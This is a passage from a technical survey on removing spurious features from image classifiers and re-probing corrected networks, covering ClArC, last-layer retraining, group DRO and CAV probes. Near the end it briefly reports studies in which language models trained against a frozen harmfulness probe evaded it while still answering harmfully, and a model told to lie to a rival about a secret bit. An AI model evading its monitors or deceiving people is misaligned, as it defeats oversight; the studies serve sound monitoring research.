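| A-ClArC | 65.0 | 63.3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 11.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 66.5 | 64.0 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 10.1 |

On images with the timestamp, A-ClArC and RR-ClArC differ by 0.7 points, which is one standard error. A-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity by 80% and RR-ClArC by 88%. Judging by their TCAV scores, however, RR-ClArC removed the timestamp's influence and A-ClArC hardly reduced it. Much of this contrast arises because the TCAV score doesn't measure magnitude. The small effect that remains after A-ClArC still pushes most images the same way, whereas after RR-ClArC its sign is nearly random.

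Relevance gives a third result, with the timestamp keeping most of its original share in both networks, so the measures cannot all be estimates of the same remaining use.

In all twelve combinations of network and dataset, RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on images with the artifact, tying with P-ClArC in one. But lower sensitivity did not always go with higher accuracy. For ResNet-18 on the X-rays, A-ClArC lowered sensitivity from 3.01 to 0.37 and raised accuracy on brightened images from 46.3% to 57.4%. P-ClArC lowered sensitivity only to 1.20 but raised accuracy to 70.7%. If the gradient for P-ClArC was taken after the edit, the two sensitivities are not comparable, because only A-ClArC's head still receives a component along the artifact direction that varies.

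### A timestamp that some classes need

An artifact for one class can be a core feature for another. A network should not use a timestamp to recognise a tench, but the features that respond to timestamps also help it recognise a digital clock. To find such classes, Dreyer and colleagues added the timestamp to images and selected the 20 classes whose logits rose most, including "digital clock", "web site" and "scoreboard".

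A-ClArC and P-ClArC edit activations that all logits share, so they cannot apply a correction to "tench" without also applying it to "digital clock". With VGG-16, both methods lowered accuracy on clean images of the selected classes. RR-ClArC can set $m_i$ to 1 for "tench" and to 0 for every other class, which reduces the penalty to $S_{\text{tench}}^2$. The selected classes kept their accuracy when RR-ClArC was restricted in this way, but lost it when the penalty covered all classes.

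With ResNet-18, P-ClArC raised accuracy on the selected classes instead. P-ClArC moves every image to the same value along the CAV, so an image that starts below that value gains some of the timestamp direction. This helps if the image shows a clock.

The class-specific penalty has a limit that follows from how logits become probabilities:

$$p_{\text{tench}}=\frac{e^{f_{\text{tench}}}}{\sum_i e^{f_i}} .$$

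Even if the correction stops a timestamp from affecting $f_{\text{tench}}$, the timestamp can raise the logit for "digital clock" and so lower the probability of "tench". The network may therefore still classify a photograph of a tench with a timestamp as a digital clock.

Bareeva and colleagues give a similar example with horses. A network may use the hurdles in showjumping photographs as a shortcut for "horse", but the hurdle direction overlaps with the direction for stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. Editing the activations only when the network predicts "horse" would preserve its ability to recognise zebras. In both examples, removing every trace of the feature from the representation would make the classifier worse.

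### Medical images and heart recordings

Pahde and colleagues applied P-ClArC and RR-ClArC to the three medical image datasets with inserted artifacts. For ResNet50, with the artifact on every test image, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 28% to 76% for the black circle, from 62% to 96% for the timestamp and from 44% to 79% for brightness. Accuracy on clean images stayed within a percentage point of its original value, and the TCAV scores moved to within 0.07 of 0.5.

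With a vision transformer, RR-ClArC reduced the sensitivity to 0.00 on all three datasets, but accuracy on images with the artifact barely improved:

| | Clean images, uncorrected (%) | With artifact, uncorrected (%) | With artifact, RR-ClArC (%) | With artifact, RRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle | 81 | 27 | 31 | 59 |
| Timestamp | 93 | 42 | 42 | 54 |
| Brightness | 80 | 25 | 31 | – |

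RRR left more sensitivity along the CAV (0.24 for the circle and 0.14 for the timestamp) but recovered more accuracy. This is likely because the artifacts also move the transformer's activations in directions that the CAV does not cover. A CAV at the last layer detected all three artifacts with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but an artifact can be detected from just one of the directions in which it appears.

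The opposite happened with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Pahde and colleagues added a constant signal to the first second of one channel in half of the recordings that showed an enlarged left ventricle. When every test recording contained this signal, the uncorrected network wrongly detected the condition in 43% of the recordings that did not show it. RR-ClArC reduced this to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%. Yet the distance between the TCAV score and 0.5 grew from 0.06 to 0.09 with RR-ClArC and 0.10 with P-ClArC. Judged by that distance alone, both corrections would be rejected, even though they removed most of the errors.

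### Judging a method by its own target

In the ImageNet table, RR-ClArC has the lowest sensitivity along the CAV and RRR has the lowest relevance on the timestamp. Each method does best on the measure closest to its own penalty, which is why Dreyer and colleagues expected RRR's low relevance. A low value on that measure shows that the optimisation succeeded, but it is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the artifact.

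Suppose the CAV in the two-feature model comes from biased images, so it points along $(1.6, 2)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. With a large $\lambda$, RR-ClArC forces the head's weights to satisfy $1.6w_1+2w_2=0$, and training settles on a multiple of $(1,-0.8)$. The sensitivity along the CAV is then exactly zero, but the output still depends on the artifact. The output is proportional to $c-0.8s$, so a band-aid now counts as evidence of malignancy. On images where band-aid and diagnosis agree as usual, accuracy falls from 98.7% to 55.9%. Fitting the CAV within one class avoids this error, but any other feature that accompanies the artifact can still tilt the direction.

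The problem remains even when the direction is correct, because RR-ClArC penalizes only the slope at the training activations. Its penalty would be zero for the earlier head whose output is flat at $u=0$ and $u=3$ but rises by 4 in between, so the correction would leave the whole effect in place.

Anders and colleagues recognised the same circularity in their own tests. To imitate natural artifacts that they could not easily paste into images, they added the CAV to the activations of test images. They point out that passing this test is not enough for P-ClArC, since the same CAV defines the edit. A-ClArC passed such a test for all four artifacts they examined closely. But for one of them, a coloured pattern in photographs of ocarinas, relevance maps showed that the network still relied on the full pattern, probably because the CAV did not capture it.

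Inserting the artifact into images avoids this circularity, provided that the correction was not trained on those images. If accuracy on such images is used to choose $\lambda$, it becomes a target too, and the final test needs images that were not used for that choice. The optimised quantity is still worth checking, because a high sensitivity after RR-ClArC means that training failed to reduce the sensitivity that its loss penalises. Training after the frozen layer cannot change decodability at that layer, so unchanged decodability there is not a sign of such a failure.

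## Last-layer retraining and the coexistence of core and spurious features

The ClArC methods need an estimate of the artifact's direction, and an error in that estimate carries over into the correction. Last-layer retraining works without this estimate, but it requires a small set of images in which the spurious feature does not predict the label, and a backbone that has learned both the core and the spurious feature.

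### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call their version deep feature reweighting. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the biased data.
2. Discard the head, freeze the backbone and compute the representation of every image in a set $B$ that contains equally many images from each group.
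3. Fit a new linear head to these representations by logistic regression.

For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, the new head minimises

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\ln\bigl(1+e^{-y(\mathbf w^\top\mathbf a(x)+b)}\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^m|w_j| .$$

The balanced set usually comes from the validation data. Kirichenko and colleagues keep every image in the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups has 133 validation images, so $B$ has 532, far fewer than the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 backbone. The penalty on the weights matters with so few images because it sets many of the weights to zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. To use more of the data, Kirichenko and colleagues fit ten heads on different random selections and average their weights.

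They also tested the method on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1% of the training images show blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Backbone trained on | Head trained on | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | Same images as the backbone | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| All groups | Balanced validation images | 92.9 | 88.3 |
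| All groups | Balanced training images | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| No minority groups | Same images as the backbone | 31.9 | 21.7 |
| No minority groups | Balanced training images | 89.9 | 89.0 |

Retraining on validation images lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the spurious feature helps on data with the usual bias.

Retraining the head works less well on images the backbone was trained on. The backbone has fitted the few minority images closely, so their activations differ from those of new images of the same kind, and the head learns from unrepresentative examples. This problem doesn't arise if the backbone wasn't trained on the minority groups, which explains why the last row beats the third on CelebA.

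Backbones trained with eight different settings on Waterbirds learned almost equally useful features, even though some failed much worse than others before retraining. Their worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards.

### Unchanged encoding, changed use

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the linear head, so it can change how the network uses the background without changing how the network encodes it. Probes on the frozen layer give the same result as before. If replacing a land background with water changes the representation by $\Delta(x)$, the output changes by $\mathbf w^\top\Delta(x)$, where $\mathbf w$ is the head's weight vector, and retraining can alter only $\mathbf w$. The new head can shrink this product by giving no weight to neurons that respond to the background, or by weighting them so that their contributions cancel.

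Two further tests support the idea that bird and background reach the head as roughly separate contributions. In the first, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained on ordinary Waterbirds images from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The first network could already recognise the birds, but the background often outweighed them. In the second test, adding the network's outputs for the bird alone and the background alone gave a good approximation of its output for the whole image.

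Kirichenko and colleagues decoded only the core feature from the representation, so their results do not show how well the network encoded the spurious feature, the background. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured this by fitting the same kind of linear classifier to predict the spurious attribute. They used group-balanced data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising the bird. For a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds without data augmentation, the classifier's worst-group accuracy at telling land from water was 91.4%, and retraining the head cannot lower that figure because it leaves the representation unchanged.

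A spurious feature does not always become easier to decode when a network learns to use it as a shortcut. On CelebA, where gender was the spurious feature, fine-tuning made gender less decodable from many of the networks that Izmailov and colleagues tested. A standard ResNet-50 in the same study still had a worst-group accuracy of only 44.0%. By contrast, Mendelson and Belinkov found that ordinary fine-tuning made the artifact they studied easier to decode from BERT. A change in decodability during training therefore does not reliably show whether a network has come to depend on a feature.

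The balanced data remove the reward for using the background, but they do not force $\mathbf w^\top\Delta(x)$ to zero on every image. This is consistent with the results on ImageNet and with Wang and Lu's measurements, in which the background still influenced predictions after last-layer retraining.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted two new heads to classify objects into nine broad classes. They trained one head on ordinary photographs and the other on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, then tested both on images that combined an object and a background from different photographs. The first head classified 14.8% of these images by background instead of object, and the second 11.2%. When they swapped the background behind an object, the prediction stayed the same 87.5% of the time with the first head and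 92.4% with the second. Training on random backgrounds reduced the dependence on backgrounds, but much of it remained.

Last-layer retraining was more clearly limited in correcting texture bias. When an image combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the original ResNet-50 followed the shape in 21.4% of its shape-or-texture decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head on a version of ImageNet with painting-like styles in place of the original textures. This raised the share to 34.0% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the head on both versions gave a 30.6% share of shape decisions and 74.5% accuracy. A network trained from the start on the stylised images followed shape in 81.4% of decisions, so the frozen features apparently did not represent shape well enough for a linear head to do the same.

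Retraining the head also tests the backbone. A large gain in worst-group accuracy shows that the core feature was present but underweighted, but a small gain can mean that the feature is missing, that a linear head can't extract it, or that the original head already weighted it well.

### Better features or better weights?

Izmailov and colleagues used this test to find out why group DRO works. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. Training only on the group with the highest current loss would make training jump between groups, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After each batch it multiplies the weight by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, where $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, so groups with persistently high losses come to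 dominate training.

A network can also memorise the images in a small group, driving its training loss on them to zero without improving on new ones. An adjusted version of the objective therefore adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant and $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C=1$, this term is 0.13 for the 56 training images of water birds on land and 0.02 for the 3,498 of land birds on land. The smaller group must therefore reach a lower training loss before the algorithm gives priority to the others.

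Izmailov and colleagues trained networks with and without group DRO, then retrained the last layer of each on balanced validation images. Early stopping here means choosing the point in training with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, original head | Waterbirds, new head | CelebA, original head | CelebA, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.9 | 91.1 | 44.0 | 89.4 |
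| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.7 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO, full training | 68.5 | 88.2 | 66.3 | 90.4 |

With the original heads, group DRO with early stopping led standard training by 21.8 points on Waterbirds and 46.6 on CelebA. With retrained heads, it trailed by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and led by 1.7 on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO gains mainly by weighting features better, not by learning a better representation of the core feature. The last row supports this conclusion. Further training undid most of group DRO's benefit on Waterbirds, but retraining the head restored most of it, so the core feature had survived.

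The same pattern appeared with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy with their original heads and the highest with new ones. The penalty evidently improved how the head weighted the features, but not the features themselves.

This comparison concerns only the core feature. Two backbones can support equally accurate bird classifiers even if one encodes the background more strongly, so group DRO may have changed the encoding of the background despite the similar scores. The scores do show, however, that a large gain in worst-group accuracy is not evidence that the encoding has changed.

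The test also needs examples from every group, which medical data may not provide. In the chest X-rays Izmailov and colleagues used, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, which treats the condition. Networks used the drain as a shortcut and missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients. No known image showed a healthy patient with a drain, so the researchers could not build a balanced set and trained the new head on all the validation images instead. The AUROC for the group with the worse results rose only from 68.8% to 71.6%. The skin images Nauta and colleagues used also lack examples from one group.

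### What pretraining contributes

Last-layer retraining works only if the backbone encodes the core feature so that a linear head can separate it from the spurious one. The Waterbirds backbones did this even when the background predicted the label perfectly, but they had first trained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a head to an ImageNet backbone that had never trained on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%, only 4.2 points below the full method. When they trained the backbone on Waterbirds alone, from random weights, retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. With fewer than 5,000 training images, the network had not learned to recognise birds well.

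Larger pretraining sets make Waterbirds even less informative about what a network learns from biased data. Izmailov and colleagues tested a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, that had been pretrained on a version of ImageNet containing many of the same bird species. With a new head, it reached 94% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% afterwards.

CelebA is better evidence because it has over 160,000 training images and pretraining matters less. A backbone trained from random weights reached 85.0% with a new head, compared with 73.1% for an ImageNet backbone without fine-tuning, so biased training itself taught the network much of the core feature.

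Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from random weights on images with two halves. The top half showed the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which determined the true label and was a harder digit (7 or 9), an item of clothing (coat or dress), or a vehicle (car or truck). When the two halves indicated the same class in 95% or 99% of training images, a retrained last layer decoded the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the spurious half.

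When the halves always agreed, the networks ignored the bottom half, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. New heads fitted to these networks still recognised the bottom digits with 99% accuracy and did well on clothing. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted heads for the bottom half, which reached 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles. Training with both halves did no better than this for clothing and vehicles. The edge and curve detectors that a network uses to recognise a 0 also help it recognise a coat, so only the result for digits shows that biased training taught the network something specific about the core feature.

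### How a shortcut slows the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied why it matters so much whether a shortcut's correlation with the label is perfect. They used strings of bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. In one experiment, the label was the product of ten particular bits, and the shortcut was the product of four others. The shortcut agreed with the label on a fraction $\rho$ of the examples. Products of more bits are harder to learn, so the network learned the shortcut first.

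Once it has done so, the best it can do with the shortcut alone is to give the shortcut's answer a probability of $\rho$. In logistic regression, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Examples that agree with the shortcut make up a share $\rho$ and each pull with strength $1-\rho$. The others make up a share $1-\rho$ and pull with strength $\rho$. The average is $2\rho(1-\rho)$, compared with $\tfrac12$ for an untrained network that gives both labels equal probability. Learning the shortcut thus multiplies the gradient towards the core feature by

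$$4\rho(1-\rho),$$

which is 0.36 at $\rho=0.9$, 0.04 at $\rho=0.99$ and 0 at $\rho=1$. The core feature emerges more slowly as the correlation strengthens, and if the correlation is perfect, nothing in the loss rewards learning it. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, a network with an unlimited supply of new examples eventually learned the core feature perfectly even at $\rho=0.99$. With limited data, slower learning led to worse final performance.

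*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a stronger result for a network with one hidden layer. The label depends on whether two input bits are equal, so neither bit predicts it alone. A third bit is the shortcut, and the other inputs are noise. The result applies when the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. After the network trains on about as many examples as it would need to learn the label without a shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong.

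In their proof, the weights on the shortcut grow exponentially at first. The network then classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute little gradient and the weights for the core feature stay small. Last-layer retraining would have little to amplify. The theorem covers a limited period of training, so it doesn't rule out that the core feature emerges later. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that, when the correlation has a fixed strength below 100%, the network does eventually learn the core feature without forgetting the shortcut.

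### Why the shortcut stays

Qiu and colleagues also found that learning the core feature does not always displace the shortcut. In their networks, the hidden neurons split into two groups, one responding mainly to the shortcut's bits and the other to the core feature's. At a correlation of $\rho=0.9$, the shortcut remained decodable long after the network had learned the core feature, and the head's weights on the shortcut neurons remained large. At about $\rho=0.6$, the shortcut became less decodable as training went on. The correlation therefore has a lower limit for coexistence as well as an upper one.

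A simplified model explains the persistence. Let the core neurons contribute $\gamma_c$ to the logit of the correct label, and let the shortcut neurons contribute $\gamma_s$ to the logit of the shortcut's label. Up to a constant factor, the average loss is

$$L=\rho\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(\gamma_c+\gamma_s)}\bigr)+(1-\rho)\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(\gamma_c-\gamma_s)}\bigr).$$

Before the network learns the core feature, $\gamma_c=0$, and the loss is lowest at $\gamma_s=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, or about 2.2 for $\rho=0.9$. As $\gamma_c$ grows, the best $\gamma_s$ falls. Qiu and colleagues give its limit as zero, but the formula gives a different answer. For large $\gamma_c$ the loss is approximately

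$$e^{-\gamma_c}\bigl(\rho e^{-\gamma_s}+(1-\rho)e^{\gamma_s}\bigr),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $\gamma_s$ to zero gives

$$\gamma_s=\tfrac12\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

which is half the starting value, or about 1.1. A network with a very large $\gamma_c$ can classify every example correctly and still change its logit by 2.2 whenever the shortcut flips. Its accuracy would give no sign of this.

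On balanced data, $\rho=\tfrac12$, so both formulas give $\gamma_s=0$. This is why retraining the head helps even if the core feature is already well learned. Consistent with the model, Qiu and colleagues found that last-layer retraining sharply reduced the head's weights on the shortcut neurons relative to its weights on the core neurons. Retraining helped most early in training, when the core feature was still weak and the shortcut had the most influence.

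This reweighting is possible because the neurons separate into two groups. In image classifiers, Qiu and colleagues could not sort the neurons by their inputs, so they fitted one head for the core feature and another for the spurious one. Few neurons had large weights in both heads. In their bit strings, though, the two features occupy different positions, and they acknowledge that real data may not separate them so neatly.

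### Noisy labels and mixed features

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show what happens when features mix. They consider a network that predicts a number $y$ from a core feature $x_1$ and a spurious feature $x_2$. In the simplest version,

$$y=x_1+\varepsilon_{\text{core}},\qquad x_2=y+\varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

during training, where the two noise terms have variances $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. In the test data, $x_2$ is pure noise. The best prediction on the training data combines both features:

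$$\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

The noisier the link between the core feature and the label, the more weight goes to the spurious feature. Suppose the backbone has a single neuron, which computes this mixture. A new head can only rescale the neuron. Scaling it up recovers more of $x_1$ but also amplifies the noise in $x_2$. If $x_1$ has variance 1, the best rescaling leaves an avoidable error of

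$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}.$$

With $\eta_{\text{core}}^2=0.1$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2=0.4$, this is 0.02, so the head recovers nearly all of the core feature. Exchanging the two variances raises it to 0.62, and most of the core feature is lost. For networks with more neurons, Ye and colleagues prove that the error after retraining approaches the best possible error when the core noise is much smaller than the spurious noise. The error can be many times the best possible one when the core noise is much larger than the spurious noise.

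They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping labels so that the core noise rose from 0% to 10% while the spurious noise stayed at 5%. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. They grouped the images by background only, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The drop came from training the backbone rather than from fitting the new head to noisy labels. When they fitted a head with the same noisy labels to features from a pretrained backbone that had never been trained on Waterbirds, accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 93.1%. Once the core noise reached 6%, training the backbone on Waterbirds gave lower accuracy than leaving it as pretrained.

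Freeze then Train, the proposed remedy, keeps part of the pretrained representation. It computes the main directions of variation in the pretrained features without using labels, freezes these as a quarter of the new representation, and trains the rest normally. At 10% core noise, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 92.4%. The method protects features that biased training would otherwise overwrite. These may include the spurious feature, which is harmless only if the new head does not use it.

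### What a new head cannot recover

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured such losses layer by layer. They trained parts of a network on biased data and other parts on clean data, then recorded the error on clean test images. Write $E(\text{backbone},\text{head})$ for that error, with $b$ for biased training and $c$ for clean. The harm done by the shortcut is $E(b,b)-E(c,c)$, and one way of dividing it is

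$$E(b,b)-E(c,c)=\underbrace{E(b,b)-E(b,c)}_{\text{recovered by a clean head}}+\underbrace{E(b,c)-E(c,c)}_{\text{core feature forgetting}} .$$

If the error rate is 5% for the fully clean network, 25% for the fully biased one, and 9% for a biased backbone with a clean head, then a new head removes 16 of the 20 percentage points of excess error, and forgetting accounts for the other 4.

A second quantity, $E(b,b)-E(c,b)$, compares a biased and a clean backbone when both have biased heads. Tsoy and Konstantinov call it spurious feature encoding, but it doesn't measure decodability. If a clean backbone represented a watermark as clearly as a biased one, the difference could be zero even though a probe would find the watermark in both.

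They moved the cut between backbone and head through six blocks of layers to trace where spurious feature encoding and core feature forgetting arose, using four architectures on Waterbirds, CelebA and small photographs with digits as watermarks. Shallow layers contributed most to spurious feature encoding, and deep layers to core feature forgetting. No single block accounted for all of either effect in the watermark experiments they report in most detail, and the pattern varied considerably with the dataset and architecture.

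If deep layers have discarded part of the core feature, one could retrain the network from an earlier layer, but this requires more balanced data than most benchmarks offer. With the same few hundred Waterbirds images, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% by retraining the last layer, 90.7% by retraining the last block and 35.6% by retraining every layer from scratch.

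## Re-probing corrected networks

Retraining the last layer cannot change what a probe recovers from the frozen features. A correction that retrains the backbone can, so one has to probe the corrected network again. Re-probing has four steps:

1. Choose a layer without looking at the test images, and use the same layer in both networks.
2. Record the activations of the same images in the uncorrected and the corrected network.
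3. Fit a CAV to each set of activations, using images balanced across the four combinations of diagnosis and artifact.
4. Score both CAVs on new images, balanced in the same way, and compare.

The choice of layer can be unstable. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests and chose the layer separately for each test split, using only the training data. For one Llama model, the choice ranged from layer 12 to layer 23. Probing every layer takes longer but avoids favouring one network by accident. It also shows whether a correction has moved the encoding to another layer.

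The two networks should also have been trained for the same length of time. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, found that the accuracy of probes for three artifacts changed from epoch to epoch during ordinary fine-tuning of BERT. Training runs also differ by chance. Mendelson and Belinkov trained every network with five random seeds, and the compression of the artifact labels in their uncorrected network had a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds. A difference of that size between a single pair of networks would not be evidence of an effect.

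### Old and refitted CAVs

An auditor who already has a CAV for the uncorrected network might simply apply it to the corrected one. This can go badly wrong. Suppose training rotates every activation vector by a matrix $\mathbf R$ and rotates the weights of a linear head in the same way. No prediction changes, because

$$(\mathbf R\mathbf w)^\top(\mathbf R\mathbf a)=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf a .$$

A new linear probe would also detect the artifact as well as before. But if the rotation turns the artifact axis by 90 degrees, the old CAV points along an axis that now encodes something else, and its score can fall to chance. The auditor would then report that the artifact was gone, although the network encodes and uses it exactly as before.

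Smaller rotations lower the AUROC less. If the activations with and without the artifact form two spherical Gaussians of equal variance, with means $d$ standard deviations apart, the best direction has an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A CAV at an angle $\theta$ from that direction reduces the separation to $d\cos\theta$. If the best direction has an AUROC of 0.90, a CAV rotated by 30 degrees has an AUROC of 0.87, and one rotated by 60 degrees has 0.74.

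Tsatsos measured this on four language models and two successors of each, one that a developer had trained on the reasoning of a stronger model and one tuned to follow instructions. The direction from safe to harmful prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that did not affect the probes' output.

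Rotation alone is weak evidence that a correction has affected the artifact. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and most of them rotated about as much in the reasoning models. Estimation error also adds to the apparent rotation. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that two estimates of the same direction in the same layer, each from half of the data, had a cosine similarity of 0.970, or an angle of 14 degrees.

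None of these successors was trained against the probe. An old probe becomes much less trustworthy when the training objective includes its score. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), language models trained to lower the score of a frozen harmfulness probe still produced harmful answers, although their activations moved across the probe's boundary. Updating the probe throughout training reduced the harmful answers, and a freshly fitted probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as in the original model.

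Refitting the CAV accounts for any change in the direction that encodes the artifact, but the new CAV may detect a different trace of the artifact than the original did. If two neurons both respond to the band-aid and the correction silences one of them, a refitted CAV can use the other and score as well as before. Testing both the original and refitted CAVs on the corrected network helps distinguish some of these cases.

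| Old CAV | Refitted CAV | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The old axis still carries the artifact |
| Fails | Succeeds | The axis moved, or the refitted CAV uses another trace |
| Fails | Fails | This kind of probe cannot recover the artifact from this much data |
| Succeeds | Fails | The refit went wrong, perhaps for lack of images |

In the second case, it helps to apply the refitted CAV to the uncorrected network. If the CAV detects the artifact there, it probably relies on a trace that existed before the correction. If it doesn't, the axis has probably moved.

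Refitting a probe can suggest that a network has changed when it has not. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, instructed a Llama-3.1-8B model to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, using 14 variants of the instruction. Probes for the true bit, refitted for each variant on conversations with allies, had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A single probe, fitted under a reference instruction and then frozen, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the variant where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the frozen one scored 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out conversations with allies.

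The cause is an extreme form of label confounding. The true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so labels from conversations with allies cannot determine which of the two a probe detects. A CAV for band-aids would have the same defect if every benign probing image showed a band-aid and no malignant one did. Adding conversations with rivals to the probe's training data solved the problem in Jayabahu's experiments. For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to deceive rivals, the AUROC in the final layer rose from 0.006 to 1.000, though the mixed training set was also about twice as large.

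### Detecting an artifact and finding its direction

The right kind of CAV depends on its purpose. As in the earlier two-neuron layer, the weights that best detect an artifact can point away from the direction in which it moves the activations. The angle between the two depends on the noise. Suppose that a band-aid again adds $(1,0)$ to the activations. Each neuron has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and an unrelated feature adds a random amount with variance 1 along $(\sin\tau,\cos\tau)$. Among the weight vectors $(1,w)$, all of which respond equally to the band-aid, the one with the least noise has

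$$w=-\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2+\cos^2\tau},$$

as Pahde and colleagues prove. For $\tau=45°$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$ this is −0.83, which puts the classifier's direction 40 degrees away from the band-aid's. With Gaussian noise, the AUROC is 0.95 along the classifier's direction and only 0.82 along the true one.

A correction that merely rescales neurons can also turn the artifact direction one way and a refitted classifier's weights the other way. If a neuron's activations are multiplied by 10, the artifact's effect on that neuron also grows tenfold, but logistic regression without a penalty divides the neuron's weight by 10 to compensate. If the artifact direction and the classifier's weights were both $(1,1)$ before the change, they become $(10,1)$ and $(0.1,1)$, which are 79 degrees apart. Standardising the neurons first reduces this problem.

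Dreyer and colleagues measured alignment in real networks by comparing each CAV with the average change in activations from inserting the artifact. In VGG-16, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 for the pattern-CAVs of all three inserted artifacts, but below 0.6 for CAVs from four kinds of linear model, including support vector machines. Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the features brought classifier-based CAVs closer to the true direction, though pattern-CAVs were still closer.

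Better-aligned CAVs usually worked better when Pahde and colleagues used them to correct networks with RR-ClArC. One ResNet-18 had learned to associate a timestamp with melanoma. When every test image had the timestamp, correction raised its accuracy from 54% to 59% with a support-vector CAV and to 73% with a pattern-CAV. Accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 82% with the support-vector CAV and to 76% with the pattern-CAV. On brightened X-rays, however, the support-vector CAV did better, with 73% accuracy against 67% for the pattern-CAV.

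Pahde and colleagues suggest that a classifier's weights may be better for detecting whether an artifact is present. A re-probe that measures decodability should therefore use a classifier, while corrections and sensitivity tests should use a pattern-CAV. Each comparison should use only one kind of probe. In the two-neuron example, probing the uncorrected network with a classifier and the corrected one with a pattern-CAV would show a drop of 0.13 in AUROC even if nothing had changed. Reusing an old CAV on another network may be an exception to this rule about which probe to use, because *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman, 2026) found that probes based on a difference of means transferred best between language models, matching or beating logistic regression.

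### Corrections that made the artifact easier to decode

Mendelson and Belinkov re-probed BERT after several corrections that work through a second, weaker model. The weak model picks up the artifact, and its predictions then determine how much the main network learns from each example. In debiased focal loss, for instance, the loss on an example is

$$-(1-p_b)^\gamma\log p_m ,$$

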